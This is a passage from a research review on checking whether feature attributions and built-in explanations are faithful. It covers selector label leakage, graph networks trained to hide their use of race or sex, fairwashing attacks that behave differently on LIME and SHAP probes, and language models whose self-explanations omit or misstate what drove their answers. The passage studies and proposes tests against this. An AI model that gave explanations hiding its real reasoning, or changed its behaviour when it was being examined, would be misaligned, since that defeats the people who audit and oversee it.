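A selector can also mislead through label leakage, which Zhou and colleagues did not see in their experiments. If the selector and the classifier are trained together, the selector can predict the label from the whole input and encode it in its choice of features. The handshake in the previous section is an example.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) produced an extreme case by training L2X's selector and classifier together on images of handwritten digits, with the selector allowed only one pixel per image. The classifier was 96.0% accurate. The selector can encode the digit in the position of the pixel it chooses, even though one pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit. A choice among 784 positions can carry up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

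They also proved that, even when training reaches the optimum, a selector trained to use as few features as possible will select at most one feature per input if the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes.

Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X to detect leakage. It trains a separate classifier on inputs with random features hidden. This classifier is not trained on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn the code. The table compares each method's own classifier with the separate one on the digits. INVASE is another method that trains the selector and classifier together. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' alternative, trains its classifier on random selections.

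| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, which is close to guessing.

In a subtler kind of leakage, the selector leaves out features that determine which other features matter. In one synthetic dataset, the label depended on $x_1$ and $x_2$ if $x_{11}$ was negative and on $x_3$ to $x_6$ otherwise. A selector can use $x_{11}$ to choose the relevant group without selecting $x_{11}$ itself, because the classifier can infer which rule to apply from the group it receives. L2X selected $x_{11}$ for only 24.3% of inputs and INVASE for 41.1%, although it determines the rule for every input. REAL-X always selected $x_{11}$, but 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant,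 compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

EVAL-X is much less able to detect this problem. On the same dataset, L2X's selections scored 68.4% accuracy under EVAL-X and REAL-X's scored 68.6%, even though L2X usually left out $x_{11}$. EVAL-X also measures whether the selected values predict the label, not whether the original classifier used them.

Post-hoc methods can leak the answer too. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied methods such as LIME and SHAP that produce separate scores for each class. Keeping only the features with the highest scores for one class removes evidence against that class. In their example, a patient's chance of returning to hospital is 55% based on the full discharge summary, but appears to be 80% without the word "denies" in "denies chest pain". They proved that scores for the true label can make a subset of the features look more predictive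 than all of them together. Using scores for the predicted label prevents this on average but can still make the prediction look too certain for individual inputs.

The full list of signed scores avoids the problem because "denies" would still appear, with a negative score. But if a white box check compares only the top positive features, a leaky reference and a leaky attribution can omit the same evidence and appear to agree.

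### Graph networks with irrelevant explanations

In self-explaining graph networks, the built-in explanation can differ greatly from the features that determined the prediction. These networks classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds, by extracting a small subgraph as the explanation and passing only that subgraph to a classifier.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The task is to decide whether a graph has more red nodes or more blue ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are useless for the task because they are always present. A network can count the red and blue nodes, then output the green node as its explanation if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier can then be right every time using only the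 colour of that node, even though the explanation contains no red or blue nodes.

Five published designs can provably reach the best possible loss while giving explanations that hide what the network uses. Three designs were deliberately trained to give such explanations on the coloured graphs and on three real datasets of digits, molecules and sentences. In 11 of the 12 combinations of design and dataset, the resulting explanations matched the intended ones with an F1 score above 92%, and accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. Someone who controls the training could therefore hide a network's use of race or sex behind harmless-looking explanations.

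Irrelevant explanations also arose without any manipulation. On digits converted to graphs, the network SMGNN was 86.8% accurate but highlighted the background. Another network, GSAT, was 94.7% accurate and highlighted the digit. Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that favoured short explanations, in one design keeping as little as 1% of the nodes instead of the usual 50%. The results show that the problem can occur in normal training, but they don't measure how common it is with default settings.

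Many tests of faithfulness miss these explanations. A common one deletes everything outside the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. If only the green node remains, there are zero red and zero blue nodes, so the network selects green and gives the same answer. Camburu and colleagues' check for handshakes, which feeds the selected words back into the network, would pass this explanation for the same reason. It would catch the violet node, because the network also selects green when given only a violet node. Passing the check therefore makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

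Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) instead. It keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if any of the resulting graphs changes the prediction. With 50 such graphs per original graph, it rejected 48% to 49% of the planted explanations on the coloured graphs and at least 94% on the digits and molecules. A test that replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph rejected at most 3% on the coloured graphs.

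Missing half of the bad explanations is a serious weakness for someone checking a single prediction. It matters less for choosing a reference, because a network that fails on half of a sample is clearly unsuitable. EST can also reject a faithful explanation if the partly restored graphs are unlike anything in the training data. It also cannot detect padding, since GSAT returned the entire graph as its explanation for the sentences and EST rejected none of these explanations.

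Even when a model does select the smallest subgraph that determines the class, that subgraph can be a poor reference. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that such minimal explanations can have zero faithfulness on some tasks, because a faithful explanation must include every part of the graph that could have caused the prediction.

### Language models' explanations of their own answers

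A language model's design does not ensure that its explanation matches the computation behind its answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the faithfulness of such explanations is questionable because a model generates them in the same way as any other text, without access to information about how it arrived at the answer. They also doubt the usual tests of faithfulness, because deleting words can make a model refuse to answer, and a model may still predict a review's sentiment correctly after all the emotive words are removed. Answers can also change between runs or because of a missing comma.

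Attributions for a model's answer correlate only weakly with attributions for its explanation. Across four datasets and two Llama models, Admoni and colleagues found average Spearman correlations of 0.11 to 0.22 using LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 using a version of integrated gradients. The correlations were about equally weak for right and wrong answers. Training the models to prefer well-matched explanations raised the correlations, but the gains did not carry over from one attribution method to the other. Both methods are post-hoc estimates, so these correlations cannot establish how faithful the explanations were.

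Tests of behaviour avoid this circularity and give more favourable results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about realistic cases such as whether a patient has heart disease. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five other language models acted as observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

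$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

For 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the result was between 11.0% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider lacks.

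However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, explaining this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a phrase into a question and recorded whether it changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Before training, the two were nearly uncorrelated for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Fine-tuning the models to predict which phrases would change their answers raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence above 0.66. But the models still often left those phrases out of their explanations, even when prompted to explain, so they could predict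 an influence without reporting it.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate mentions raised the correlation between influence and mention to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset not used in training. The improvement transferred poorly between random phrases and statements of the user's opinion. Cheah and colleagues tested only inserted phrases, so a trained model might still misreport the influence of the original words.

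These results make explanations useful evidence about a model, but they don't justify using a model's list of word importances as reference scores. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. An explanation can do that by naming one decisive factor, but reference scores must all be in the right order or have the right sizes.

### How errors in the reference affect agreement

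A simple bound shows how much an imperfect reference weakens the check. Let $a$ be the correlation between a post-hoc attribution and the true scores, and let $b$ be the correlation between the reference and the true scores. After centring each list and scaling it to length 1, correlations become products of vectors. With $t$ for the true scores, $m$ for the attribution and $r$ for the reference,

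$$m=a\,t+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,u,\qquad r=b\,t+\sqrt{1-b^2}\,v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are uncorrelated with $t$. They represent the errors in the two lists. Multiplying $m$ by $r$ gives their agreement:

$$m\cdot r=ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;(u\cdot v).$$

The last factor is the correlation between the two sets of errors, which can be anything from −1 to 1, so the agreement lies within $ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$. The same bound holds for cosine similarity, Spearman correlation, and averages of any of these over many inputs.

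If the attribution scores and the built-in scores both correlate at 0.8 with the true importances, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1, and it is 0.64 if their errors are uncorrelated. In that case, a study that requires a correlation of at least 0.7 would fail an attribution method that is as accurate as the built-in scores.

The bound also holds when the agreement and $a$ swap roles. The table shows what an observed agreement of 0.9 implies about the attribution.

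| Reference's correlation with the truth | Attribution's correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.19 to 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.9 |

If a reference's agreement with the true importances is 0.6, a perfect attribution would also agree with the reference at 0.6. An agreement of 0.9 is therefore a warning sign, because any figure above 0.6 means that the attribution shares some of the reference's errors. To reach 0.9, the two sets of errors must have a correlation of at least 0.84. An agreement of 1 would mean that the attribution was exactly as inaccurate as the reference.

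Shared errors can also reverse a ranking of methods. Suppose the reference has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, method A has 0.9 and method B has 0.7. If the errors are all unrelated, A has a correlation of 0.72 with the reference and B has 0.56, which is the right order. But B's correlation with the reference can be as high as 0.99 if their errors are similar, as could happen if both produce blurred heatmaps.

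### Checks to run on the reference

For a model that is supposed to be additive, researchers can change one feature at a time and recompute the scores. The output should change by exactly as much as that feature's score does, and no other score should change. If the model has pair terms, the scores for pairs that include the feature may change too. The coefficients $F(x)/x_1$ would fail this test, because changing any feature that $F$ uses would change the first feature's score. The B-cos unit would also fail, because changing the second feature changes the first one's contribution.

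For a selector, a few tests together cover most of the known failures:

- Restore random parts of the unselected input, as EST does, and count how often the prediction changes.
- Replace unselected features with values from other inputs. This can reveal features such as $x_{11}$, which affect the prediction by changing what the selector picks.
- Train a separate classifier on randomly hidden inputs and give it the selected features. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the selection is a code.
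- Record how much of the input the network selects, since selecting everything passes all three of the other tests.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the scores on data where the network has to use known features, before anyone relies on the scores for real data. The features should include decoys that resemble the informative ones, because attention and rationales both had trouble with these. If editing the data adds a mark to only one class, the network can recognise the other class by the mark's absence, so the place where the mark would have been also counts as relevant.

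A successful dry run shows that a type of network can produce faithful scores, but the network trained on the real data may behave differently. Attention and the explanations of some graph networks changed greatly from one training run to the next. The other checks must therefore use the same trained network that supplies the reference scores.

The tests also need checking. A researcher can deliberately train a network to give irrelevant explanations and see whether the chosen test rejects them. Using several tests is safer than using one, since Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable. If the built-in scores fail, a researcher can still report how well they agree with a post-hoc method, but only as a comparison between two estimates.

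## How the results compare with other ways of checking attributions

Most models have no built-in importance scores, so researchers usually check attributions in other ways. They change the input and record what happens to the output, build a network whose workings they know in advance, or measure how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output. These checks work on more models than comparing attributions with built-in scores does, but they often give different results, and the cause of a bad result is harder to find.

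### The blame problem

In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it*, Rahnama describes a problem with most evaluations of attributions. When an attribution does badly on a test, it is often unclear whether the attribution method or the model is at fault.

In one example, LIME gives high scores to a bird's body in a photograph, but the network still predicts a bird when a researcher blanks out the body. This result counts against LIME in the test. Rahnama blames the network, which may be unreliable on such an unnatural image. However, the network might instead recognise the bird equally well from its head. LIME and the network would then both be right, and the test would be at fault for removing only the body when either the body or the head is enough to identify the bird.

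Other tests are similarly ambiguous:

- Continuity tests add a little noise to the input and expect the attribution to stay much the same. If the input is close to a decision boundary, the model's own behaviour may change sharply, and a faithful attribution should change too.
- Randomisation tests scramble a network's weights and expect the attribution to change. Rahnama argues that the scrambled network may still make meaningful predictions. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from networks that learned from random or corrupted labels, not from networks with scrambled weights. Measuring accuracy after the scrambling would settle the matter.
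- In some studies, people use attributions to predict a model's output. They may do badly because they misunderstand the data, or do well because they already know the subject.

Rahnama argues that the white box check avoids the problem of telling whether the model or the attribution method caused a mismatch, because the reference comes from the unaltered model itself. This rules out the model as the cause, but it doesn't prove that the method is at fault, because a different baseline, a poor choice of agreement measure or a bug can also lower the score. SHAP's low scores on logistic regression are an example.

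Rahnama also acknowledges that each class of model needs its own reference, that the choice of agreement measure can change the result, and that success may not carry over to black-box models.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test replaces features with baseline values, starting with the highest-scoring feature, and records the output after each step. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the highest-scoring features first, so the output should rise quickly. A preservation test replaces the lowest-scoring features first, so the output should change little. Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under the resulting curve.

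The baseline can determine which attribution scores better, even on a linear model. For the earlier model $f(x)=1+2x_1-3x_2+0.5x_3$, with input $(1,2,3)$ and feature means $(3,1,0)$, the order that lowers the output fastest is $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$ if the test replaces features with zeros, and $x_3$, $x_2$, $x_1$ if it replaces them with their means. The model's contributions give the first order and the exact SHAP values give the second, so each scores better only when the test uses the same baseline.

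Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this result. On a linear model, Gradient × Input, integrated gradients and occlusion are optimal for deletion when the baseline is zero. When the test adds uniform noise instead, they find that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. In the noise case, the average effect of changing a feature depends only on its weight and not on its value. (Noise between 0 and 1 raises the output when the weight is positive, so the order that lowers it fastest actually starts with the most negative weight.)

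Picard and colleagues found the same thing on a deep image network. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the baseline. The ranking by insertion score was much more stable, but about 80% of that score came from images very unlike the training data, so a method could do well by quickly making a strange image look normal. Baselines that removed more information also tended to produce stranger images.

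The same problem arises with text. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that a deletion test is itself an attribution method, since deleting a single word gives that word's leave-one-out score. On film reviews, they compared leave-one-out with Marg, which replaces each word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE, which scores a phrase by blanking out the rest of the sentence. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

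| How the test changes the review | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes high-scoring words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces them with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Blanks out low-scoring words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scored best on the test that most resembled it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these tests to compare methods at all. That goes too far if someone wants to know what happens when words are deleted, but scoring best on such a test doesn't show that a method is more faithful in general.

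### Accurate attributions that do badly on deletion

Rahnama and colleagues ran deletion and preservation tests on the same additive models they used for the white box check. The two kinds of evidence clashed most clearly for logistic regression on the Breast Cancer dataset:

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with reference scores | 0.882 | 0.871 | 0.803 |
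| Deletion (higher is better) | 23.76 | 13.73 | 73.34 |
| Preservation (lower is better) | 11.20 | 26.94 | 5.04 |

Permutation importance was the least accurate of the three methods but did far better than the others on both tests. The most accurate method also had the best deletion score for only eight of the 20 logistic regressions, about what chance would produce. On the six datasets without categorical features, where the accuracy figures are more trustworthy, the two measures agreed only on Iris.

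The averages conflict less, with SHAP having the best average accuracy and average deletion score for both linear regression and naive Bayes. But deletion scores depend on the scale of the output, so one weather dataset, Wizmir, contributes about 45% of SHAP's average for linear regression. Permutation importance had the best average preservation score for naive Bayes, but it would have had the worst without Spambase.

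The model can't be the cause of the clash on logistic regression, because its log-odds are a weighted sum for any input, however unusual. One likely cause is that the test ranks features by absolute score and then measures the absolute change in the predicted probability, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel out. If three features contribute 3, −2.5 and 1 to the log-odds, removing the first two lowers the log-odds by only 0.5. With an inaccurate attribution that ranks the third feature above the second, the test removes the first and third instead, which lowers the log-odds by 4 and gives a better deletion score.

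Deletion scores can also fail to distinguish methods that differ in accuracy. On five datasets of simulated robot arms, SHAP and permutation importance had identical deletion and preservation scores to two decimal places, although their correlations with the reference scores differed by 0.025 to 0.08. For naive Bayes on HR, all three methods had a deletion score of 67.5, but their correlations with the reference scores ranged from −0.28 to −0.081.

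### Networks with hand-set weights

Researchers who set a network's weights themselves don't have to guess how it works. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls such a network a "glass box" and contrasts it with a "grey box", where researchers alter the data to be more confident about which cues a trained model uses.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built an image classifier with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. Each image contains patches of different colours on a plain background, and the network predicts which colour covers the most pixels. It detects the colours, then counts the pixels of each, so every pixel in a patch is relevant, and pixels of other colours count against the predicted colour.

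They set the weights by hand because designing the data was not enough. In an earlier trial, they trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre.

Zhang and colleagues compared each attribution with the known pixels by F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant with the share of relevant pixels that the attribution highlights. A score of 0.5 was a pass. Several failures came from the settings:

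- Integrated gradients failed with its usual black baseline but passed with the image's true background, a very dark grey.
- LIME scores groups of pixels rather than single ones. It failed when one common algorithm chose the groups but passed with two others.
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check deletion and insertion tests. One version of the network responds erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, while the other ignores them. They ranked the attribution methods by their agreement with the known pixels and again by their results on each test. The table gives the Spearman correlations between these rankings. Sensitivity-N removes random groups of features and checks whether their total scores match the change in output.

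| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

When the network was erratic, the insertion ranking was essentially unrelated to the true ranking. This suggests that the stable insertion rankings in Picard and colleagues' study could have been consistently wrong.

Unfamiliar colours explain only part of the disagreement, since the insertion correlation was still 0.42 when the network ignored them. Several methods had almost the same insertion curve in that version, so their ranking may have been partly arbitrary. F1 also depends on the size of the scores, while insertion depends only on their order.

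A bad result on a hand-built network can't be blamed on uncertainty about what the model does, but it can still come from the method's settings or from a reference that measures something else. Another limitation is that the network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only image tasks and no transformers.

### AXE, a score that needs no reference

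Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a score called AXE that requires neither reference scores nor artificial inputs. It measures whether the features an attribution ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

1. Take one input and the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores in its attribution.
2. Using only those features, find the $k$ most similar inputs in the dataset.
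3. Predict the model's output for the original input from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for the other inputs and report how often the prediction matches the model's actual output.

For example, suppose a model predicts class 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive and ignores an unrelated feature $x_2$. An attribution that ranks $x_1$ first scores close to 1, because inputs with similar values of $x_1$ get the same prediction. One that ranks $x_2$ first scores about 0.5 if the classes are balanced.

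The published steps for AXE don't include removing the original input from its own set of neighbours. Anyone implementing AXE needs to do this, because with $k=1$ each input would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour and every attribution would get a perfect score.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on fairwashing, in which someone hides a model's discrimination behind harmless-looking explanations. They used an existing attack on LIME and SHAP, in which the model bases its decisions on race or sex for realistic inputs but switches to a harmless "foil" feature for the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates.

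The researchers then wrote the explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature as most important and others naming a foil. They compared AXE with PGI, which measures how much the output changes when the top features change, and PGU, which does the same for the remaining features. They tested ten combinations of dataset and attack, using one lending dataset and two criminal justice datasets. AXE ranked the correct explanation above the foil explanation in all ten, PGI in seven and PGU in three. AXE scores ranged from 0.955 to 1.000 for the correct explanations and from 0.680 to 0.765 for those naming a foil.

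This is good evidence that AXE resists this attack, because AXE never uses the artificial inputs on which the model changes its behaviour. But the test was easy for AXE. Each model used only one feature on realistic data, so that feature alone predicted the output almost perfectly.

AXE works less well when features are correlated, because it gives high scores for features that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose the model above ignores $x_2$, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.99. An attribution that wrongly ranks $x_2$ first would still score about 0.95.

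AXE can also undervalue features that matter only in combination. If the class depends on whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, neither feature may predict it alone, so each would score about 0.5 with $n=1$. A low AXE score can therefore mean either that the attribution is wrong or that the neighbours don't reflect how the model uses the features.

AXE also ignores the sign of each score and uses its size only to choose the top features. AXE's chance level depends on how common each prediction is. On the crime dataset, explanations that named neither the protected feature nor a foil scored 0.781 to 0.793, slightly above the foils in every setting.

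### Whether reference scores hide differences between models

Rawal and colleagues developed AXE partly because they think comparison with an ideal explanation can hide differences between models. They give the example of a linear model with coefficients of 0.7 for $x_1$ and 0.3 for $x_2$. Any attribution with two positive scores, the larger one for $x_1$, matches these coefficients on feature order and sign. It would also match coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, although those two models use $x_2$ very differently.

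*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to a "Rashomon set", a set of models with similar predictions. If models with coefficients of $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.5, 0.3)$ make similar predictions, rank and sign measures would favour the same explanation for both, which could hide the difference between them.

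The objection is convincing when a study uses one ideal explanation for every model, such as a human annotation of an image. It is much weaker for a white box check, which uses contributions from the model being explained. For the input $(1,2)$, a model with coefficients $(0.7,0.3)$ has contributions of 0.7 and 0.6, so $x_1$ matters more. A model with coefficients $(0.5,0.3)$ has contributions of 0.5 and 0.6, so $x_2$ matters more. The correct attributions therefore differ between the two models, even under a measure that compares only ranks.

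Rank measures can still miss the difference for other inputs. For the input $(1,1)$, both models rank $x_1$ first, but Euclidean distance would detect the difference, so the weakness is in the rank measure. Rawal and colleagues make a related complaint, that the reference is the same for every input. This complaint, too, applies to coefficients but not to contributions.

The objection applies more strongly to AXE, which uses only the dataset, the model's predictions and the attributions. If two models make the same predictions on the dataset but use different features, any given attribution gets the same AXE score for both. Rawal and colleagues say that AXE can distinguish models whose predictions differ. The white box check can also distinguish models that make the same predictions, if they have faithful built-in scores.

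### Whether failure on simple models carries over to complex ones

Rahnama and colleagues argue that a method that fails on simple models is very unlikely to be accurate on complex ones. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about their hand-built networks.

Success on a linear model can be weak evidence that an attribution method works on nonlinear models. Gradient × Input returns the exact contributions on every linear model. But suppose a model's output equals $x$ up to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$, the gradient is zero, so Gradient × Input gives the feature a score of zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

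How much a failure counts against a method depends on the cause. Wrong answers on even one model refute the claim that a method works on any model, and Zhang and colleagues' test relies on this logic. However, someone using the method usually wants to know whether it works on a particular model with particular settings. Integrated gradients failed on the hand-built network because of its default baseline, and changing the baseline fixed the problem. A failure is even weaker evidence against a method when the method and the test define importance differently. For example, SmoothGrad would fail a comparison with contributions on a linear model but would still measure the model's sensitivity correctly. A bug in how the software handles categories, however, would probably affect complex models too.

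There is limited evidence on how results change from one model to another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares a linear classifier with a small neural network, both using features extracted from inside a language model. It measures the effects of changing 116 of these features. SHAP's importance scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.256 for the linear classifier and 0.279 for the network. SHAP did not reliably predict the direction of the effects for either model.

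The similar results are consistent with failures carrying over, but two classifiers are too few to establish a pattern. SHAP was also scored against the effect of an intervention, not the terms of the linear classifier, so it could have described both classifiers correctly and still scored poorly.

Results can differ greatly even between two similar complex models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) adjusts a word-deletion score for the best and worst results possible on each model, so that scores can be compared across models. On long Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 on a version of BERT but only 0.44 on a version of RoBERTa, a closely related language model. The paper suggests that RoBERTa fits the methods' assumptions less well, but it doesn't test this. If scores vary this much between similar networks, a single score on a linear model is unlikely to predict them accurately.

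Sun and colleagues' experiment with a piecewise linear network varied complexity more directly, but agreement could have fallen there even if the methods made no errors.

A better test would keep the explainer, baseline and output scale the same while making the model more complex. With ten features, there are only 1,024 sets of known features, so a researcher can compute exact Shapley values for a neural network as well as for a logistic regression. Running KernelSHAP on both would show whether its errors on the simple model predict its errors on the complex one.
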